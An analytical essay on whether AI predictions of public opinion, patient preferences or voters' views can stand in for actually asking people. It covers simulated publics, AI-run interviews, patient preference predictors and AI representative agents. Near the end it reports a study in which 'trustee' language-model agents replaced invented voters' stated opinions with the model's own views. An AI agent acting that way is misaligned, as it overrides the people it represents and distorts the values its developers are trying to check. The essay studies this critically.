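Their worry about blind deference is harder to answer, because it grows as the model improves. When a politician claims to speak for the people, opponents can say that the people want something else. If everyone believes that a machine can accurately predict what the people want, nobody can credibly dispute its output. A government with a perfect Multivac could tell dissenters that they were opposing their own will. People would then find it harder to argue for changing a decision, even though public opinion changes partly through such arguments.

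In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) want simulated publics to supplement participation, not replace it. They worry about "representational authority", where decision-makers treat a simulated community's acceptance of a policy as if the real community had accepted it. They warn that institutions may prefer simulation because real participation would be slower or more expensive, or because participants might resist. The possibility of resistance is especially concerning because a developer who expects angry participants has a motive to use a model even when asking people would be cheap. The paper also points out that people who agree to share their data have not thereby agreed to be simulated.

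*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that members of a community should help to choose the scenarios, the people whose behaviour is simulated, and the outcomes measured, not just comment on finished results. Before the results inform policy, community members should also receive them in plain language, with an account of what the model can't capture and a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation. These conditions would give a simulation more legitimacy, but they would also remove much of its cost advantage, because the developer would have to consult people about how to simulate them.

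Some other criticisms of simulation would not apply to a perfect model. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* concludes that its results are a reason not to let simulated participants replace the public in policy decisions, but those results are about accuracy. The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run the 2023 Anthropic exercise, is developing tests of whether a model can predict the full range of a group's opinions. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) notes that these tests do not address whether anyone should use synthetic opinion to make policy.

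### The case for counting people nobody asked

It is unfair to compare a perfect prediction with an ideal consultation in which everyone takes part, because real consultations include few people. Survey results are already used to represent everyone outside the sample. The Public Record survey questioned 51,993 people, about one in 5,000 of the US population aged 16 or over, and weighted their answers to represent that whole population. The people who were not questioned did not authorise this and had no chance to change the questions.

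| Method | Shows what people want | Authorises a decision | Lets people change the question | Lets people reason together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opinion survey | Yes, with some error | No | Only by refusing to answer | No |
| Polis consultation | For those who take part | Only if the organiser agrees to be bound | Yes, by writing statements | A little |
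| Citizens' assembly | For its members | Only if the organiser agrees to be bound | Sometimes | Yes |

A survey offers people little that a perfect prediction doesn't, apart from the chance to refuse. If a survey is a good enough basis for adopting a principle, an equally accurate model seems good enough too. But the comparison could also mean that neither should settle the matter alone, just as governments consult opinion polls but don't pass laws on the basis of polls alone.

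Asking people doesn't necessarily give them power. Beltoft and colleagues borrow a scale from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 work on citizen participation. The bottom of the scale is participation staged to legitimise decisions that organisers have already made. In the middle, organisers inform and consult people but can ignore what they say, and at the top, citizens share or hold power. If a perfect prediction replaced a consultation in the middle of the scale, people would lose the chance to be heard but not the power to decide, since the consultation never gave them that power.

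Insisting on real participation can also favour people with time to spare. Suppose 500 people have free evenings and 500 work in the evenings, and 30% of the first group and 80% of the second support a principle, or 55% overall. If 60% of the people with free evenings vote and only 20% of the evening workers do, the principle gets 170 of 400 votes, or 42.5%, and fails. A perfect prediction of all 1,000 people's views would give the correct figure of 55%.

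Low participation is normal. Revel and Pénigaud report that typically only about 8 to 13% of people invited to a citizens' assembly accept. Lequeu and colleagues point out that sparse votes on consultation platforms can also misrepresent consensus, conflict and minority support, so leaving the missing votes blank doesn't guarantee that the results represent people fairly.

Consultation also takes people's time. If 50 organisations that use AI each asked everyone for half an hour four times a year, each person would spend 100 hours a year responding, or two and a half working weeks. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes "Democratic Proxy Citizens", language models that would fill gaps in participation and forecast votes on new proposals without constant surveys.

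People who will never take part often have no influence unless someone predicts their opinions. In Enoch's terms, a good prediction doesn't give them the last word, but unlike ignoring them, it can protect them from rules that conflict with their deep commitments. This is a strong reason to estimate absent people's opinions and let those estimates influence the result, but a weaker reason to stop inviting them. A developer who knows that evening workers are missing can also hold sessions at lunchtime or pay people to take part.

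### Asking has become cheaper too

AI has reduced the cost of asking people as well as the cost of predicting what they would say. In-depth interviews used to require a human interviewer. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) presents a free, open-source platform on which a language model can interview thousands of people. Researchers can adapt it to a new topic almost instantly. Anthropic built a similar tool, Anthropic Interviewer, and tested it on 1,250 professionals. Anthropic wrote that to understand AI's changing role in people's lives, "we need to ask people directly".

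In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to take part in interviews. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did so within a week, in 70 languages. The largest earlier qualitative studies the company could find had about 60,000 participants each. If a human interviewer can do six interviews a day, about 2,700 interviewers would have needed a full working week to do the same work.

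Rao's *AI Moderated Research Cost* puts the price of an AI-run interview at $85 to $150, compared with $150 to $2,500 with a human moderator. Rao works for Listen Labs, which sells AI-run interviews, so these figures may be optimistic. At those prices, 400 AI-run interviews would cost $34,000 to $60,000, and recruiting a random sample could add to that. Collecting votes cost less than $7 per person in the Remesh runs on rules for AI assistants. A prediction may cost a tiny fraction of that, but saving tens of thousands of dollars is a poor reason not to ask people about rules for a system with millions of users.

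As with the vaccine surveys, a very large sample can still be unrepresentative. The 80,508 participants were all Claude users who chose to take part, and Anthropic acknowledges that they had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. In the Public Record survey, 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job losses, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. A developer that consults only its own users will probably underestimate such fears.

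AI interviewers also don't reduce the time participants spend. If each interview took 15 minutes, the 80,508 interviews took about 20,000 hours of participants' time. Prediction therefore still has an advantage when a developer has many minor questions.

AI-run interviews also involve some inference. Claude read the transcripts and assigned each person's main hope for AI to a single category, so the published percentages depend on a model's interpretation. But people can correct a misreading of their words much more easily than they can dispute a prediction about views they never stated.

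### Exploring, drafting and adopting

The value of asking people depends on what the developer will do with the answers. When a developer is only exploring, an inferred opinion can be useful even if it isn't very accurate. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of AI agents in urban planning, suggests using a simulated audience to anticipate what the public might ask about a proposal, such as how much it will cost and how long it will take. Organisers can then prepare better information before the consultation. Simulated audiences tend to be less varied than real ones, but real participants can still raise missed questions during the consultation, and organisers don't need the public's permission to list possible questions.

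When a model helps with drafting, as in the Habermas Machine and the Remesh process, its predictions determine which statements people vote on. A perfect model would never wrongly discard a popular statement, but the developer would still choose which statements it scored. Participants should therefore be able to add statements after seeing the shortlist. The developer could also promise a vote on any discarded statement if, say, 1% of participants request it.

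As another safeguard, Beltoft and colleagues suggest marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. They call a provision settled when deliberation leads to agreement, and contested when groups still disagree after informed deliberation. A contested provision includes the minority's preferred wording, with the same standing as the main text. A model could help find provisions that are likely to divide people, but it couldn't decide their labels, because "settled" and "contested" both require people to have actually deliberated.

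Adopting a binding target, which the developer will train the system to follow, requires more than an accurate prediction. People also need a way to approve or reject the target and to revise it later. They could vote on the target as a whole rather than on every principle, after a smaller group has worked through the details with help from a model.

How much authorisation a target needs also depends on how much power the system has over people. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's rules can often switch to another, and the company behind it is not a state, so Pettit's argument about domination applies only loosely. It applies much more strongly if a single AI system decides who receives welfare benefits and people have no alternative. A developer who could perfectly predict that 80% of the public would approve of that system's rules would have little reason to fear a public vote on them.

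## People who cannot be asked, and people who let a model answer for them

The case for asking people is weakest when they can't answer, as with a patient in a coma, or when they have chosen to let a model answer for them. Predicting the patient's preferences doesn't take a choice away from her, because she can't make one. People who choose to let a model answer have given it permission to do so, which accuracy alone doesn't provide.

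### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make an important decision when their doctors need one. Most people leave no written instructions, so a *surrogate*, usually a relative, decides for them. In many countries surrogates are supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. The main alternative, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains, is to act in her *best interests* by choosing whatever best promotes her overall well-being.

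*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her by tube. Under substituted judgment, the decision depends on what S would have said, even if her doctors would choose differently for themselves.

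Relatives are often wrong about what treatment a patient would want. Researchers test them by asking patients what they would choose in imagined situations, then asking each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than the legal next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. Doctors did worse than surrogates. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%.

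Like Remesh's accuracy, these figures should be compared with the accuracy of a simple rule, and Shalowitz and colleagues tested one. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and does not want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were easier than average. The rule uses no information about the individual, so knowing the patient gave surrogates no overall advantage over it.

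Two ways of predicting patients' wishes can be equally accurate but make different errors. In one survey, 75% of American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that always refuses treatment in that situation is right for that 75% and wrong for everyone else. Surrogates who are right 75% of the time in both groups are just as accurate overall, but they get treatment for three-quarters of the patients who want it.

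### Predicting a patient's choice

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed refining the simple rule with a *patient preference predictor*. A large survey would record people's treatment choices and traits such as age and gender, and a program would use the results to estimate what an incapacitated patient with the same traits would choose. Doctors could show the estimate to the surrogate or, more radically, use it instead of a surrogate.

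Critics such as Sharadin and John object that group statistics are not the patient's reasons. If 80% of women like a patient, S, would refuse tube feeding, that isn't why S would refuse it. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require human surrogates to know the patient's reasons. If S's husband remembers her saying she would refuse, following her wish respects her even if he never learned why. But his evidence, unlike the statistics, came from S herself.

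The personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues propose would avoid much of this objection. It would be a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. It would also estimate how strongly she held her preferences and how much she wanted her family involved. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a later reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) imagine the model citing a 1990 email in which a patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. His family could check that email and weigh it against what else they know, although the model might not have based its prediction on it.

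Starke and Jox raise a different worry, that such a model could default to opinions common in its original training data. The family would then receive a generic answer that looked personal. Starke and colleagues have since used other machine-learning methods to build a prototype that was up to 70.6% accurate. That is close to the 68% in the 2006 review, but the comparison is weak because surrogates were 78% accurate on easier cases.

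Researchers can't ask patients in comas whether a predictor got their preferences right, so they have to test it on people who can still answer. The choices those people imagine making may differ from the ones they would really make. Patients who recover can be asked, but the illness may have changed them. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people shortly before they lose capacity.

It is also unclear what the predictor should predict. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might refuse an injection she would otherwise want. Earp and colleagues think the predictor should follow her deeper values and recommend the injection. If they are right, predicting the choice she would have made would count as an error, so the usual accuracy tests would measure the wrong thing.

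Another objection is that families would lose their role. Relatives might feel they had to prove a machine wrong, and some patients care more about who decides than about the decision itself. Earp and colleagues answer that the predictor should be optional and human surrogates should remain responsible. They also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

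Surrogates seem open to using models that predict what patients would want. In interviews with 26 surrogates for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea, but many wanted surrogates to control how doctors used the predictions. Some feared that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. A developer that predicts public opinion has a conflict of interest like the hospitals' if some of the possible answers would cost it money.

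### Children, future people and people out of reach

Substituted judgment suits a patient like S because she had formed values before her injury, can't answer now, and needs a decision that mainly affects her. If she were likely to wake up next week and the decision could wait, her doctors should wait and ask her. Other groups share only some of these features.

| Person | Has formed relevant values | Can answer now | Can answer later |
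|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in a coma | Yes | No | Only if she recovers |
| Young child | Partly | Partly | Usually |
| Someone not yet born | No | No | Yes, after the rule takes effect |
| Adult without internet access | Yes | Yes, by post or in person | Yes |
| Adult who ignored the invitation | Usually | Yes | Yes |

Children have never been adults, so a surrogate cannot reconstruct what their earlier adult self would have chosen. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, ask whether doctors could instead use a prediction of the child's future preferences. They discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant even though her doctors believed she would soon die without it. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad she did.

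Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish what an adult Hannah would choose if she could return to the moment of decision from what she would later be glad had happened. These can differ because the decision may change her. Someone who has a treatment as a teenager may build an identity around it and endorse it for that reason, but would have endorsed refusing it just as sincerely had they refused. The evidence is also skewed because studies of former patients include only survivors. If Hannah had refused the transplant and died, nobody could have asked her at 18 whether she regretted refusing. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that predicted future preferences can help adults judge a child's best interests but can't justify substituted judgment.

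The problem is worse for people not yet born, who may approve of a principle only because they grew up talking to a chatbot that follows it. Even an accurate prediction of their approval would then be no reason to adopt the principle. The developer has better reason to consider their likely interests and keep the principle easy to change, so that future people can decide for themselves.

Adults who are hard to reach in a consultation already have opinions, so predicting those opinions makes more sense. But models may be least accurate for these people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) warns that language models may poorly represent groups that contribute little to the training data, such as remote indigenous communities without internet access.

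Most people who don't respond to a consultation don't belong to any of these groups. Suppose 15 of the 600 silent people in the 1,000-person example are in comas or have advanced dementia. Their opinions could change overall approval by at most 1.5 percentage points. The medical case for substitution applies to those 15, but the developer could still ask the other 585.

### Appointing an AI representative

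People who can answer may prefer not to answer every question. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that would vote on each piece of legislation. Citizens would decide how much freedom their agents had and could step in on any issue. Existing systems are much more limited.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good representative by the outcome. An agent doesn't need to use the same words as the person, as long as the group reaches an equally good decision. In simplified form, the agents' error is

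$$\max_{\tau}\;\bigl|\,V_\tau(\text{people}) - V_\tau(\text{agents})\,\bigr|$$

where $\tau$ is a procedure for reaching a decision and $V_\tau$ is how much the participants would value the result on average. Taking the maximum means that the agents must do well under every procedure considered.

The test used data from the Habermas Machine, in which small groups of British participants had written opinions, read a draft group statement and criticised it. The agents wrote only the criticism, after seeing the person's opinion on the question. The best agents also saw what the person had written on other questions, and agents that saw demographics instead of those answers did much worse. When trained agents replaced one or all of the participants, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Another model made those predictions, and the participants never said whether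 they accepted the agents' work.

Replacing one person with an agent, even an untrained one, often made little difference to the final statement, probably because the Habermas Machine tends to ignore unusual criticisms. An agent could therefore badly misrepresent a participant with an unusual view without affecting the outcome, but she would still have good reason to object to what it wrote in her name. Nobody had appointed these agents, and Jarrett and colleagues intend them for simulations, not as substitutes for human accountability.

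On Habermolt, a public website, people do appoint their agents. The agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file that the user can edit. It looks for new discussions at intervals the user sets, and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user's views. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may propose one itself. The site then uses the Schulze method to pick a winning statement. If a new statement arrives later, the site places it in the middle of each agent's ranking, a position that neither the user nor the agent chose, until the agent next returns.

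The *Habermolt* paper measures how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after the agent interviewed the user on the topic. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer files did not write more distinctive opinions. The language model's own habits seem to have replaced some of the users' views, although the users may really have agreed.

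Gudiño-Rosero studies *augmented democracy*, in which digital twins extend each citizen's participation to more decisions. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained language models on data from half the volunteers and predicted the other half's choices from traits such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without. Some models' predictions often changed when the two policies appeared in the opposite order.

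These twins were built without using any of the person's own choices, so they are closer to demographic profiles than to appointed representatives. The models are also several generations old. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models are not ready for a full system of this kind. The thesis also simulates attacks in which someone words an opinion to manipulate the model that writes a group's statement, and a user who appoints an agent doesn't agree to let other people steer it.

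### Questions the user never foresaw

Suppose a woman tells her agent what she thinks about chatbots' tone and privacy. A year later, the agent votes for her on whether chatbots should report users to the police. She agreed to have an agent, but she may never have thought about this question.

People accept unforeseen decisions from human representatives. Lavi compares appointing an agent to hiring a lawyer, who can act for a client without consulting them on every step. But a client usually knows what the lawyer has been hired to do, can ask for an explanation, and can hold the lawyer responsible for mistakes. Consent to an AI agent can similarly cover new questions if the user chose which subjects it may handle and has a realistic chance to overrule it. On Habermolt, the agent itself judges whether it knows enough to take part.

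Habermolt's users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, but of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. Correcting the agent's memory changes what it writes in future but leaves its past opinions in place. An edit also doesn't show whether the user is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind.

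A weekly email shows each user the action that another language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Suppose an agent votes 200 times a year and is wrong 10 times. A user who reads all 52 emails could catch every mistake if the model always selected the right votes, but would catch only two or three if it selected them at random. The model compares each action with the agent's stored memory, so the check is weakest on questions the user didn't foresee, where the memory contains nothing relevant.

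A safer agent would send unfamiliar questions back to its user and abstain if she didn't reply. The developer would then know why her answer was missing. Checking with users would slow decisions down, but not every decision requires it. Lavi suggests separate procedures for decisions of different importance, much as constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws. A developer could let agents vote on minor rules and ask people directly about basic principles.

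### Stated views or judged interests

Political theorists distinguish a *delegate*, who votes as constituents would, from a *trustee*, who votes for what he or she thinks is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told voters in Bristol that a representative owed them "his judgment". Surrogates in hospitals often act as trustees even when the standard is substituted judgment, which requires them to choose as the patient would. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

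Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles with four language models and 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes or no vote would be for that voter. In one version, it gave each option a score $u_t$ from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods and added them up as

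$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \delta^t u_t$$

where a $\delta$ close to 1 gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total.

The choice of $\delta$ can decide the vote. Suppose "yes" scores 30 in the first period and 70 in every later one, while "no" always scores 60. "Yes" wins by 288 to 281 with $\delta = 0.9$, but "no" wins by 118 to 98 with $\delta = 0.5$. Someone has to choose $\delta$, and the voter's stated policy opinions don't determine which value is right.

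The table shows the share of invented voters recorded as supporting each policy, from the lowest model to the highest.

| Policy | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Increase immigration | 46–66% | 77–100% |
| Provide universal healthcare | 63–65% | 96–100% |
| Allow genetically modified food | 53–96% | 96–100% |
| Raise tariffs on most imports | 57–64% | 3–99% |

Experts broadly agree that genetically modified food is safe, and on subjects like this the trustees usually moved towards the expert view. On contested issues, such as immigration, they moved towards the answer the model gave when it was not representing anyone. This shift was especially large for Republican and lower-income voters. Because the models' own answers also matched the experts' on every consensus issue, the experiment can't show whether the trustees were following expert evidence or the model's own opinion. On tariffs,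 which most economists oppose, both Claude models moved sharply away from the expert view.

This makes trustee agents a poor source of alignment targets. A developer consults the public partly to find out where a model's values differ from people's. If the agents replace voters' opinions with the model's, the developer will train the next system on the values it was trying to check. The voters were also invented, so nobody could tell whether the trustees served their interests.

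An AI delegate can repeat its user's mistakes, but it can also help her reconsider them without overriding her. It could tell her that most experts disagree with her, ask whether that changes her mind, and vote as she decides.

### People who appoint no agent

People choose whether to appoint an agent, and that choice may be related to their opinions. In the 1,000-person example, 200 of the 600 silent people approve of the principle and 400 disapprove. Suppose 30% of the silent supporters and 10% of the silent opponents appoint agents, perhaps because people who like the principle also trust AI more. That gives 60 agents voting yes and 40 voting no. Even if every agent is perfectly accurate, measured approval falls only from 75% to 72%, so the principle still passes a 70% cut-off although true approval is 50%.

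By representing 100 more people, the agents narrow the possible range of approval from 30–90% to 36–86%. But only 28% of the 500 people who are still silent approve, which cannot be inferred from the agents' votes. Using those votes to predict the others' views would repeat the original mistake.

Gudiño-Rosero treats the 267 Brazilian volunteers as the whole population under study, not as a sample of Brazil. A developer should likewise count an appointed agent's vote only for the person who appointed it, because the other 500 people have not authorised anyone to speak for them.
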